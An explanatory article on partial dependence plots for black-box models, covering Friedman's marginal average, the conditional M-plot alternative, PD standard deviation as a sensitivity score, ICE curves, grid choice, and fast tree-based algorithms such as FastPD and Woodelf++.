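# Partial dependence plots and the standard deviation of the curve as a measure of sensitivity

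## What is a black-box model, and what does it mean to average over its inputs?

A partial dependence plot is a graph of how a model's average output changes when one input takes each of its values in turn and the other inputs keep the values found in the data. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced it in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), a paper mostly about a new way of building models out of many small decision trees. Such models predict well, but people can't read them, and Friedman wanted a way to see how the inputs affect the predictions. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) proposed using the standard deviation of the curve as a score for how strongly the model responds to that input, since a flat curve means that the input makes little difference to the average output. Both steps are simple arithmetic,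 but the choice of average in the first matters a good deal.

### Models that nobody can read

A prediction function takes a list of inputs, which are numbers or categories, and returns an output, usually a number. Fitting one to data means choosing, from a large family of functions, one whose outputs are close to the known answers.

In 1978 Harrison and Rubinfeld published an equation for home values around Boston, which Greenwell and colleagues reproduce. It has thirteen inputs, and its output is the logarithm of the median home value in a district. One of its terms is 0.0063 times the square of the average number of rooms per home, so anyone can calculate the effect of adding a room. Going from five rooms to six adds 0.0063 × (36 − 25), or about 0.07, to the logarithm, which raises the value by about 7 per cent. Going from seven to eight raises it by about 10 per cent. The crime rate and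 the air pollution have their own terms and do not affect this calculation. Harrison and Rubinfeld needed a long series of transformations, tests and searches to arrive at an equation this easy to interpret.

A more recent data set, on houses in Ames, Iowa, has 79 inputs. Greenwell and colleagues fitted a boosted tree ensemble to it. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the living area exceeds 1,500 square feet, and gives the same prediction to all the cases that end up in the same group (a "leaf" of the tree). In its simplest form, boosting fits a small tree to the prices, a second tree to the errors left by the first, a third to the remaining errors, and so on for many rounds. The final prediction is the sum of the trees' predictions. Each tree is easy to read, but the sum is too complicated to read because living area may appear in hundreds of the trees,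 and its effect in each can depend on the answers to other questions. Neural networks are hard to read for a similar reason. They pass their inputs through many layers of weighted sums, each followed by a nonlinear step, so a single weight means very little without the others.

People call such a model a black box. The term covers models whose workings are hidden, and Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, also apply it to models whose workings can be inspected but are too complex for a person to understand. In both cases, the user can put in any input values and see the output, which is all that partial dependence requires.

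We can draw a function of one input by plotting the output against the input. For two inputs, Friedman notes that a contour map or a surface in perspective will do. With more than two, we can't draw the whole function this way. We could fix the other 78 inputs of the Ames model and draw a curve for living area alone, but the curve may change with the values we choose for them. Even if each of those 78 inputs had only two possible values, there would be 2^78 such curves, or about 3 × 10^23.

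### Simulations and the two research traditions

Engineers often face this problem even with programs whose equations they know, such as a simulation of the air flow around a wing. A single run can take a lot of computation, and Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) point out in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* that engineers can do only a limited number of runs. The usual remedy is a surrogate model, also called an emulator or metamodel. The engineer runs the simulation at a limited set of input values, fits a function that is faster to compute to the results, and then uses that function in place of the simulation. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), for example, studies a physics model of material strength through an emulator built on 1,000 runs.

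The cheap function is often itself a tree ensemble or a neural network. So an engineer who began with an expensive black box may end up with an inexpensive one, and Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, argue that the surrogate often makes the opacity worse, since it puts a layer of approximation on top of the simulation. (Machine-learning researchers sometimes use "surrogate" for a simple, readable stand-in for a complicated model, which is a different thing.)

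Sensitivity analysis is the older of two fields that study how a model's output depends on its inputs. According to Scholbeck and colleagues, it has its roots in the design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers became available for it. Hydrologists, nuclear safety engineers and economists use it, and the European Union requires it for policy assessment. Local sensitivity analysis examines the model around a single setting of the inputs, while global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs over their whole distributions and often summarizes each input's influence as a number.

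The other field, machine-learning interpretability, developed largely on its own. Scholbeck and colleagues criticize it for failing to credit related work. One of their examples is partial dependence, which they regard as a redevelopment of a way of splitting up functions that dates back to Hoeffding in 1948.

The fields also differ in what they can assume about the inputs. An engineer can run a simulation at any combination of inputs, and often treats them as unrelated to each other. In machine-learning data, the inputs are already related, and wide regions of the input space contain no cases. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, tries to apply the older field's methods to such data. The method fits a model to a fixed sample, averages its predictions over all inputs but one, and converts the variance of the resulting curve into a standard sensitivity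 index. The proof that this works still assumes that the inputs are unrelated.

### Expectation, variance and the distributions of two inputs

Suppose a town has 100 adults, half of whom weigh 70 kg and half 90 kg. The *expectation* of a quantity is its average, with each value weighted by how often it occurs, so the expected weight here is 80 kg. The *variance* is the expected squared distance from the expectation. Every adult is 10 kg away from 80 kg, so the variance is 100 square kilograms. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, which here is 10 kg. It is often easier to interpret than the variance because it has the same units as the original quantity.

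Now add height. The adults are either 160 cm or 180 cm tall, in these numbers:

| | 70 kg | 90 kg | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **160 cm** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **180 cm** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **All heights** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The four inner cells give the *joint distribution*, which is how often each combination of height and weight occurs. The totals give the *marginal distributions*. Orloff and Bloom (2014) explain in *Joint Distributions, Independence* that the name comes from their position in the margins of the table. In the marginal distribution of weight, which counts adults of all heights together, half weigh 70 kg and half weigh 90 kg. A *conditional distribution* comes from a single row or column. Among the 50 adults who are 180 cm tall, 10 weigh 70 kg and 40 weigh 90 kg, so the conditional distribution of weight at that height is 20 per cent and 80 per cent. The expected weight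 is 80 kg in the town as a whole and 86 kg among adults who are 180 cm tall.

Real populations show the same pattern less neatly. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in US measurements from August 2021 to August 2023, the average man was about 175 cm tall and weighed about 90 kg, and the average woman was about 161 cm tall and weighed about 78 kg. The marginal and conditional distributions differ most at the extremes. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, gives the example of a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kg. The marginal distribution of weight includes people that light, but the conditional distribution at a height of two metres includes almost none.

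Two inputs are *independent* when knowing the value of one does not change the distribution of the other. Each conditional distribution then equals the marginal one, and the share in each cell of the table is the share of its row times the share of its column. In the town, every cell would then hold 25 adults. Orloff and Bloom use the example of two dice, whose numbers are independent, with each of the 36 combinations having probability 1/36. The first die and the total of both are dependent, because the first die shows a one with probability 1/6 and the total is twelve with probability 1/36, but the two never happen together.

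### Additive functions and interactions

Distributions describe the inputs. The model is a separate matter, and it too can tie inputs together or leave them apart. Molnar's chapter uses the example of predicting how fast people walk from their height and weight, and a made-up formula will do for the town:

speed in metres per second = 0.15 + 0.01 × height in cm − 0.005 × weight in kg

At 160 cm, the model's output is 1.40 for the light adults and 1.30 for the heavy ones. At 180 cm, it is 1.60 and 1.50. This function is *additive*, meaning it is a sum of parts that each depend on only one input, so for everybody, twenty extra centimetres add 0.20 and twenty extra kilograms subtract 0.10.

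If we change only the predicted walking speed for tall heavy adults, so that it is 1.60 as well, an extra twenty kilograms lowers the prediction by 0.10 for a short person and doesn't change it for a tall person. The effect of weight now depends on height, which statisticians call an *interaction*. This has nothing to do with whether height and weight are correlated in the population. Inputs can interact strongly in the model even if they are independent, or not interact at all even if they are closely correlated.

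In an example with real data, Friedman predicts the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from eleven other properties. A tree with two leaves splits on only one input, so a sum of such trees is always additive. Friedman's best additive model had an average error 57 per cent of that from a constant guess. Trees with six leaves, which can capture interactions, brought this down to 43 per cent. Much of the gain presumably came from the interaction between gallium and zirconium, which Friedman calls strong. When either was at its lowest, the prediction hardly depended on the other.

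### Averaging the other inputs away

If the formula of the additive model of walking speed were hidden, we could still find how its output depends on height. We set everyone's height to 160 cm and leave their weights unchanged. The predicted speed is then 1.40 for half the town and 1.30 for the other half, so the average is 1.35. If we set everyone's height to 180 cm instead, the average is 1.55. Because we average over the weights, the result is a function of height alone.

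Averaging a function over some of its inputs, so that it depends only on the rest, is called *marginalisation*. In the town example, the result is the partial dependence function of height. The inputs we average over are the *complement inputs*. There is one in the town example and there are 78 for living area in the Ames model, but the procedure is the same. For the Ames model, we give every house the same living area, leave its other inputs unchanged, run the model on all the houses and average the predictions, without needing to know how the model works internally.

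The two averages for height, 1.35 and 1.55, each lie 0.10 from their mean, so the standard deviation of the curve is 0.10. The same calculation for weight gives averages of 1.50 at 70 kg and 1.40 at 90 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.05. By this standard deviation, which is the 2018 measure, the model responds twice as strongly to height as to weight over the heights and weights that occur in the town.

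Setting everyone's height to 180 cm, however, left half the town weighing 70 kg, even though only a fifth of the adults who really are that tall weigh so little. Averaging over the conditional distribution of weight at each height instead would give 1.38 and 1.52. The gap would shrink from 0.20 to 0.14 because the tall adults are heavier and, in this model, weight slows people down. Friedman considered both kinds of average and chose the marginal one.

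## How is the partial dependence function defined, and why does it average over the marginal distribution?

Friedman splits the inputs into a small target subset, containing the input (or the few inputs) under study, and its complement, containing all the others. If x is the value of the input under study and c is a full set of values for the complement inputs, the model's output is f(x, c). In the walking-speed model, x is height and c is weight. In the Ames model, x is living area and c is a list of 78 values.

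Each choice of c gives its own curve in x. Friedman writes that the average of these curves is a useful summary if their shape does not depend too strongly on c.

### The integral and its estimate

The partial dependence (PD) function is

PD(x) = E[f(x, C)] = ∫ f(x, c) p(c) dc

The capital C stands for the complement inputs as they vary from case to case, and E is the expectation over that variation, with x held fixed. The function p(c) is the marginal density of the complement inputs, or how common each combination c is overall. The integral is a sum for quantities that vary continuously. It multiplies the output f(x, c) by p(c) for each possible c and adds up the results. To get p(c) from the joint density of all the inputs, we integrate over x, just as adding up a column of the town's table gave the total for one weight.

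Nobody knows p(c) for real houses or patients, so Friedman lets the data stand in for it. With n rows of data,

PD(x) ≈ [f(x, c₁) + f(x, c₂) + … + f(x, cₙ)] / n

where cᵢ is the set of complement values in row i. Common combinations count for more because they turn up in more rows. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, a model predicts a patient's risk partly from ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram that doctors measure in millimetres. The PD curve rises gently at first, climbs steeply beyond 2 mm and levels off at about 0.7 beyond 3 mm.

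If the target subset contains two inputs, x is a pair of values and the PD function is a surface. Friedman recommends putting inputs that interact strongly into the same subset, because the surface shows their interaction, which separate curves would average away. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) still uses Friedman's definition unchanged, 25 years later.

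### What the average recovers

Suppose the model is a sum of one part that depends on x and another that depends on the complement inputs, so f(x, c) = g(x) + h(c). Then

PD(x) = E[g(x) + h(C)] = g(x) + E[h(C)]

We can take g(x) out of the expectation because x does not vary there. The remaining term, E[h(C)], is the same number for every x, so the PD function is g plus a constant. In the walking-speed model, g is 0.01 × height, and the rest averages to 0.15 − 0.005 × 80 = −0.25. That gives 1.35 at 160 cm and 1.55 at 180 cm, as before. Adding a constant doesn't change a standard deviation, so in an additive model the PD standard deviation equals the standard deviation of the input's own term.

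If the model is a product, f(x, c) = g(x) × h(c), the same step gives

PD(x) = g(x) × E[h(C)]

The curve now has the shape of g, scaled by a constant factor. Neither derivation assumes anything about correlation, and Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, notes that both results hold however strongly the inputs are correlated.

In the product rule, however, the factor E[h(C)] can be zero, which makes the PD curve flat. In *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, Liu and Hiabu (2026) simulated data from the formula x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃), with independent inputs and an x₃ that averages −1. The factor multiplying x₁², x₂ × (1 + x₃), therefore averages zero. They fitted several kinds of model to 100,000 simulated cases, and every model had a nearly flat PD curve for x₁, even though x₁ has a strong effect.

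Most fitted models are neither exact sums nor exact products. To see how close a model comes, Friedman suggests computing one PD function for the input under study and another for all the complement inputs taken together, then checking how well their sum or product correlates with the model's outputs on the training data. He also suggests drawing f(x, c) for a few randomly chosen rows and comparing those curves with the average.

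### Rebuilding a product from its curves

Liu and Hiabu extend the multiplicative case to a sum of products, each with one factor per input, m₁(x₁) × m₂(x₂) × … × mₚ(xₚ). The products come in pairs, one added and one subtracted. Every factor is positive, so none can average to zero.

Consider a single product. By the rule above, the PD curve of each input is that input's factor times some constant. If we multiply all p curves together, we get the original product times some overall constant, and we can find that constant by comparing averages:

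product = (A / B) × PD₁(x₁) × PD₂(x₂) × … × PDₚ(xₚ)

Here A is the average output of the product over the data, and B is the average of the multiplied curves.

For example, let the factor for x₁ be 1 or 3 and the factor for x₂ be 2 or 4, with all four combinations equally common. The outputs are 2, 4, 6 and 12. The PD curve of x₁ takes the values 3 and 9, because the other factor averages 3, and the PD curve of x₂ takes the values 4 and 8, because the other factor averages 2. Multiplying the curves gives 12, 24, 36 and 72, all six times too large. The averages are A = 6 and B = 36, so multiplying these products by A / B = 1/6 recovers the original outputs.

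By this result, a function of p inputs, with all its interactions, is equivalent to p one-dimensional curves and one number. But the result applies to each product separately. The PD curve of the whole model is the sum of the curves of its products, and these can cancel. In the simulated example, Liu and Hiabu's model also had a nearly flat overall curve for x₁, while the curves of its separate products showed the quadratic effect. So the result helps people willing to fit a model of this form, but someone with an existing black box has only the overall curve. On 27 benchmark data sets, Liu and Hiabu's model was the most accurate of the readable models on five and among the top three on 17.

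### The conditional average

The average that Friedman rejected, over the conditional distribution, is

M(x) = E[f(x, C) given X = x] = ∫ f(x, c) p(c | x) dc

The only change is that p(c | x) replaces p(c). It is how common c is among cases where the input under study, X, actually has the value x. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) describes a crude way to estimate the resulting average, which is to average the model's outputs over only the rows whose own value of X is close to x.

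Apley calls the graph of M(x) a marginal plot, or M-plot. The name is confusing because the M-plot uses the conditional distribution, while the PD plot uses the marginal one. It comes from ignoring the complement inputs, which marginalises over them and leaves the joint distribution of the outcome and one input. Apley also points out that some software uses "marginal plot" for PD plots.

The M-plot has an obvious attraction, which is that it stays close to real cases. The PD function of height needs predictions for very tall people who weigh very little, and the model may get those badly wrong. (That problem, extrapolation, is a matter for the discussion of correlated inputs.) Friedman's objection to the conditional average would apply even if every prediction were perfect. Take the additive model again:

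M(x) = g(x) + E[h(C) given X = x]

The last term now changes with x whenever the complement inputs tend to differ between cases with low x and cases with high x. The curve therefore mixes the effect of the input with the effects of the complement inputs that vary with it. This is why the conditional average for height in the town rose by only 0.14 instead of 0.20. Friedman notes that the conditional average recovers g only when the input is independent of the complement inputs, in which case the marginal and conditional averages are the same.

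Two correlated inputs make this very clear. Let the model be

f(x₁, x₂) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation r. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For inputs like these, the expected value of x₂ among cases with a given x₁ is r × x₁, while its expected value over all cases is 0. Therefore

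PD(x₁) = b₁x₁ + b₂ × 0 = b₁x₁

M(x₁) = b₁x₁ + b₂ × r × x₁ = (b₁ + r b₂)x₁

If b₁ = 0, b₂ = 1 and r = 0.9, the predictions don't depend on x₁, so its PD function is flat and has a standard deviation of 0. The conditional curve for x₁ still has a slope of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.9, so a sensitivity score based on it would rank x₁ nearly as high as x₂, the only input the model uses.

The conditional curve can also hide a real effect. With b₁ = 0.9, b₂ = −1 and r = 0.9, the curve is flat although each extra unit of x₁ adds 0.9 to the output. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias. If we regress an outcome on x₁ and leave out x₂, the slope for x₁ includes part of the effect of x₂.

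Grömping works through a model with an interaction, 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, in which x₁ averages 10 and x₂ averages 50. The PD function of x₂ is 210 + 0.5x₂ whatever the correlation. The slope of the conditional curve at x₂ = 50, however, depends heavily on it:

| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | PD slope at x₂ = 50 | Conditional slope at x₂ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.5 | −1.66 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
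| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.66 |

The model is the same in all three rows. Grömping knows of no scientific recommendation for M-plots and includes them only as a reference for an unsuitable tool.

Marginal averaging seems right for anyone who wants to know how a model responds to an input, but one might have other questions. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) sensibly distinguishes marginal averaging, which reflects the model, from conditional averaging, which reflects the data but can make inputs with no influence appear influential. If we know only x₁ for a new case and want the best guess of the model's output, we should use the conditional average M(x₁), because it accounts for the relationship between x₁ and x₂.

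The strongest example against the marginal average comes from Bastian and Rabitz (2018), *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*. Their model is 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with standard normal inputs. As the correlation between the inputs approaches 1, x₁ and x₂ become equal and the output becomes (1 + x)², where x is their shared value. The conditional curve becomes this parabola, but the PD function remains the straight line 1 + x₁, which matches almost none of the model's outputs for inputs that actually occur. Bastian and Rabitz want the contributions of the inputs to add up to the total variance of the output, and by that standard they find the marginal version accurate only up to a correlation of about 0.3. The conditional version does even worse by the same standard, so switching to it does not solve the problem that correlation causes for partial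 dependence.

### The other inputs do not sit at their averages

The PD function averages the model's outputs, and this average can differ from the output at the average inputs. People often describe the second calculation instead, saying that a PD curve shows the effect of one input with the others held at their average values. *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions* (2025), for instance, gives the correct integral but then explains that the effects of the other variables are "held at their average levels".

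Holding the other features at their averages can hide a feature's effect. For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂², where x₂ is −1 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. The average of x₂ is 0, a value that never occurs, and holding x₂ there gives a flat curve at 0. But x₂² equals 1 in every case, so the PD function is x₁, a line with slope 1.

The misreading probably persists because it is harmless in simple models. In Grömping's example, fixing x₁ at its average of 10 gives 210 + 0.5x₂, the same as the PD function, because the formula is linear in x₁ for any fixed x₂. In an additive model, the two curves have the same shape and differ at most by a constant.

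Some software holds the other inputs constant for speed. Greenwell's (2017) paper on *pdp*, a package for drawing PD plots in the programming language R, describes another package, plotmo, that sets numerical inputs to their medians and categorical inputs to their first category. Stephen Milborrow, who wrote plotmo, calls the result "a poor man's partial dependence plot". It takes one prediction for each point on the curve, whereas a true partial dependence plot takes one per row of data for each point. According to its manual, *Package 'pdp'*, pdp now also offers this shortcut as an approximate option that is off by default.

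### The curve does not average observed outcomes

The height of the curve at x is the model's average prediction when every case is given the value x, which can differ from the average outcome among cases that actually have that value. Observed outcomes affect the curve only through the fitting of the model. In the clinical example, a height of 0.7 means that if we changed every patient's record to show severe ST depression, the predicted risks would average 0.7. The share of patients with severe ST depression who had the disease may not be 70 per cent, because those patients probably differ from the rest in age and in other ways, and the curve leaves out these differences on purpose.

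The average observed outcome at x is what the M-plot estimates, provided that the model is accurate. Suppose the walking-speed formula is exactly right. Someone with a stopwatch would then find that the town's short adults average 1.38 metres per second and its tall adults 1.52, while the PD function gives 1.35 and 1.55. Neither pair of numbers is a mistake. A gap between a PD curve and the raw averages is what we should expect when the inputs are correlated, and it isn't evidence that the model fits badly. (Whether the PD curve also predicts what would happen if we could really change someone's height is a causal question, and needs further assumptions.)

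### Probabilities or log-odds

A classifier predicts a category, usually by giving each possible category a probability p. With two categories, many classifiers first compute the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and then convert it to a probability. We can average either the log-odds or the probabilities, and the results differ because the conversion isn't linear.

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and raising an input from low to high multiplies everyone's odds by nine. The probability rises from 0.10 to 0.50 in one group and from 0.90 to about 0.99 in the other.

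| | Input low | Input high |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability, group 1** | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **Probability, group 2** | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| **Average of the probabilities** | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| **Average of the log-odds, converted to a probability** | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The input adds about 2.2 for everybody on the log-odds scale, so the model is additive on that scale and the PD function recovers the input's term exactly. On the probability scale, the input adds 0.40 in one group and 0.09 in the other. This is an interaction, and the curve shows only a mixture of the two effects. The paper on survival models describes a similar effect, in which converting the logarithm of a hazard (the momentary risk of an event such as death) into a hazard or a survival probability can create interactions.

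For a classifier with K categories, Friedman plotted the logarithm of one category's probability minus the average of the logarithms for all K. With two categories, this equals half the log-odds. Greenwell's package also uses this scale but lets the user switch to probabilities, and *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* plots probabilities. An early example page for the Python library scikit-learn, *plot partial dependence*, described the curve as the score before conversion to a probability, while a later guide, *Partial dependence plots*, allows either a probability or the model's raw score. Two PD plots of the same classifier may therefore look quite different only because of a software setting.

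Average probabilities are easier to explain to a doctor or a bank manager, while log-odds are better for seeing how the model combines its inputs. The choice of scale can also change how inputs rank by PD standard deviation. Raising a probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log-odds but less than 0.001 to the probability. Raising one from 0.4 to 0.6 adds only 0.8 to the log-odds but 0.2 to the probability. If one input mostly makes changes like the first and another mostly makes changes like the second, the first input will have the larger PD standard deviation in log-odds but the smaller one in probability.

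## How is a partial dependence plot computed and drawn?

A program that computes a partial dependence curve needs a fitted model, a table of data and a *grid*, which is the list of values of the input under study at which to evaluate the curve. Greenwell sets out the basic algorithm:

1. Copy the data, and in every row of the copy overwrite the input under study with the first grid value.
2. Run the model on the altered copy.
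3. Average the predictions. This average is the height of the curve at that grid value.
4. Do the same for every other grid value, and plot the averages against the grid.

Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ and three rows of data, (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 4). For the curve of x₁, we can use its own three values as the grid. At the grid value 1, the altered rows are (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 4), the outputs are 2, 0 and 4, and the average is 2. The whole calculation looks like this:

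| | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 | x₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1 (x₂ = 2)** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Row 2 (x₂ = 0)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 3 (x₂ = 4)** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Average** | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The PD curve is the straight line 2x₁, which follows from the product rule because x₂ averages 2. The three cells on the diagonal (2, 0 and 12) are outputs for rows in the data, while the other six are for combinations that the algorithm created.

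### One curve for each row

Each of the first three lines of the table is also a curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) named this kind of curve the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. It shows the model's output for one row of data as a single input varies and the rest of the row stays fixed. In the example, one ICE curve rises from 2 to 6, one is flat at 0, and one rises more steeply, from 4 to 12.

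The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves, because each term f(x, cᵢ) in Friedman's estimate, as a function of x, is the ICE curve of row i. In the example, the PD curve is the same as the ICE curve of row 1 only because that row's x₂ happens to equal the average.

ICE curves require no extra computation, since the basic algorithm already computes all of these predictions before averaging them. In Greenwell's pdp package, a user can replace the mean in step 3 with a median or a trimmed mean, or skip the averaging and keep every curve.

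### What it costs

The example took nine predictions. In general, a grid of k values and a table of n rows require k × n predictions. The Boston housing data has 506 districts and 446 different values for the average number of rooms, so a curve evaluated at all of those values requires 225,676 predictions. A grid of 30 values requires 15,180. The joint effect of two inputs is computed at every pair of grid values, so two grids of 30 require 455,400 predictions.

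This computation is easy with a small model but would be impractical with an engineer's simulation, which is one more reason to use a surrogate. Greenwell shows how to split it across several processors, which is easy because each grid value can be handled independently. Friedman suggests averaging over a random subset of the rows, though he expected this to help only "somewhat".

### Choosing the grid

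For an arbitrary model, the most thorough grid contains every value of the input that occurs in the data. This is the obvious choice for a categorical input or a count with few values. For a continuous input, it usually wastes computation, and Greenwell gets very reasonable curves from far fewer points.

A grid of evenly spaced points over the input's range takes less computation, but it works badly if the input is skewed. If ten cases have the values 1 to 9 and 100, ten evenly spaced points would be 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 100. Eight of them would fall in the gap between 9 and 100, and the curve would have no detail between 1 and 9, where nine of the ten cases are. A grid of quantiles (values that divide the cases into groups of equal size) places more points where there are more cases. However, it leaves few points in sparse regions, so an abrupt change there may be hard to locate.

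By default, scikit-learn's *partial_dependence* function uses 100 evenly spaced points between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the input, so the plot leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of the cases. If the input has fewer than 100 different values, the function uses those values instead. Users can change the percentiles and the number of points, or supply their own grid. According to scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), the notes for a release still in development in November, the next version will calculate the percentiles slightly differently and ignore missing values, which may shift the grid a little.

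The evenly spaced grid in pdp, as Greenwell described it in 2017, covers the input's whole range. So the two packages can draw visibly different curves for the same model and data, with pdp's extending into tails that scikit-learn cuts off. Trimming removes the part of the curve with the least data behind it. But it can also remove the most interesting part, for example if a model's predicted risk climbs steeply only for the sickest 5 per cent of patients. (The grid also affects the standard deviation of the curve, because a plain standard deviation counts each grid point equally.)

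For tree ensembles, a grid of all the input's split points captures the whole PD curve. The prediction can change only where some tree splits on the input, so the curve is flat between neighbouring split points. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) use this grid in *WOODELF++* and call the result a full PDP. In their model of fraudulent card payments, 66 points reproduce the curve for the transaction amount exactly, while 100 evenly spaced points miss some of its jumps. They also imagine a model that has learned to associate a salary left at the form's default of 60,000 with untrustworthy users. Even a grid of 1,000 values might miss the resulting spike at exactly 60,000.

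### Friedman's shortcut for trees

If the model is a decision tree, we can get a curve without running the model on the data at all. Friedman's method starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1 and works downwards:

- At a split on the input under study, follow the branch to which the grid value belongs, and leave the weight unchanged.
- At a split on any other input, follow both branches, and multiply the weight on each by the share of training cases that went that way.

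The height of the curve is the average, using these weights, of the predictions in the leaves reached. For an ensemble, we do this for each tree and combine the results. Tree-fitting programs usually store the number of cases at each split, so the computing time no longer depends on the number of rows.

The trouble is in the second rule. The cases that reach a split low in the tree are not a random sample of all the cases, because the splits above have already sorted them. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, show the consequence with two inputs, each of which is either low or high. These are the model's predictions, with the share of cases in brackets:

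| | x₂ low | x₂ high |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ low** | 10 (20%) | −5 (10%) |
| **x₁ high** | −5 (10%) | 10 (60%) |

x₂ is low in 30 per cent of all cases, so the correct height of the PD curve at a low x₁ is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5.

One tree for this model splits on x₂ first and then on x₁. The first split sends 30 per cent of the training cases to the low side and 70 per cent to the high side, so Friedman's method gives the correct value of −0.5. Another tree makes the same predictions but splits on x₁ first. For a low x₁, the method follows one branch and then reaches a split on x₂. Two thirds of the training cases at that split have a low x₂, because the inputs are correlated, so the method gives ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × (−5) = 5.

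That 5 is the conditional average, which Friedman had argued against one page earlier. For a high x₁, the correct height is 5.5, but the second tree gives about 7.9. The step in the curve is therefore 2.9 instead of 6, so the standard deviation of the curve is less than half its correct value.

More data doesn't fix the error, because the shares at each split converge to conditional shares instead of the marginal shares the method needs. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. If the inputs are independent, the conditional and marginal shares are the same, and the method approaches the right answer as cases are added. Even then, Liu and colleagues found it less accurate than averaging over all the data, because the shares low in a tree come from only a few cases.

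To see how much this matters in practice, they fitted boosted trees to 96 benchmark data sets. They split each model into parts for single inputs and for interactions, and scored each part by its average size. Friedman's shortcut produced scores that were off by more than 30 per cent in 33 of the data sets, while exact averaging over a random sample of 100 rows produced errors that large in nine. When time is short, it is therefore better to use the basic algorithm on a small sample than to use the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the sample is large enough by comparing curves computed from 100 rows with curves computed from 200.

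The shortcut is still very common. In scikit-learn, it is called "recursion" and is the default for gradient boosting, random forests that predict a number and single regression trees. To use the exact algorithm for these models, users have to select "brute". For a classifier, recursion always returns the raw score instead of the probability, and it can't produce ICE curves because it doesn't use individual rows. For one family of boosted models, it leaves out the constant that boosting starts from, which shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. The notes for version 1.10 also list a fix for an error that made recursion return wrong values for categorical inputs in several kinds of tree model. Version 1.9.0 was published in June (scikit-learn, 2026), so it presumably still contains the error.

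### Exact curves at almost the same speed

FastPD, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, keeps the speed of working inside the tree but uses the right weights. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a range of values for each input. For a given grid value x, the exact PD estimate is a sum over the leaves whose range for the input under study contains x. Each of these leaves contributes

leaf prediction × share of all rows whose complement inputs fall in the leaf's ranges

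In the example, a low x₁ can lead to two leaves. The first predicts 10 and applies when x₂ is low, which is true of 30 per cent of all rows. The second predicts −5 and applies when x₂ is high, which is true of 70 per cent. The weighted sum is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5 for either tree.

The shares don't depend on x, so FastPD can compute them in advance. In one pass, it sends the data down the tree and records at each leaf which rows would reach it if the tree ignored its splits on a given input or set of inputs. After that, computing each point on the curve takes only a walk through the tree and some lookups. The basic algorithm's running time grows with the number of rows times the number of points to evaluate, while FastPD's grows with their sum.

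Liu and colleagues timed the basic algorithm and FastPD on 20 trees of depth five with seven inputs. Each algorithm computed the partial dependence functions of all combinations of inputs at every row. With 8,000 rows, the basic algorithm took almost four hours and FastPD took about 1.3 seconds. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 rows multiplied the basic algorithm's time by 63 and FastPD's by seven or eight.

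Woodelf++, which Wettenstein and colleagues published in May 2026, goes further in the same direction. It builds a table with k rows. The first row holds every input's first grid value, the second row holds the second, and so on. It then translates each path from the top of a tree to a leaf into a logical formula about which inputs take their value from this table and which from the data. The PD value of an input is the value of the formulas when only that input comes from the table. To save time, the program computes the difference between each PD value and the model's average prediction, so an input that does not appear on a path contributes zero and the program can skip it.

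Wettenstein and colleagues compare how the running times grow. In the table below, k is the number of grid values per input, f the number of inputs, F the largest number of inputs that any one tree uses, n the number of rows, T the number of trees, D their depth and L the number of leaves per tree. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Task | scikit-learn, exact | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
|---|---|---|---|
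| **Curves for all inputs** | k f n T D | T 2^D F (n + k) | n T L + k T L D + T L 2^D D |
| **Surfaces for all pairs** | k² f² n T D | T 2^D F² (n + k² log f) | k² f² log f + n T L + k² log(f) T L D² + T L 2^D D² |

The complexity of both fast methods includes the factor 2^D, where D is the tree depth. This factor is only 64 at a depth of 6, the usual limit for boosted trees, but about a million at a depth of 20, so neither method is guaranteed to be fast for a random forest with very deep trees.

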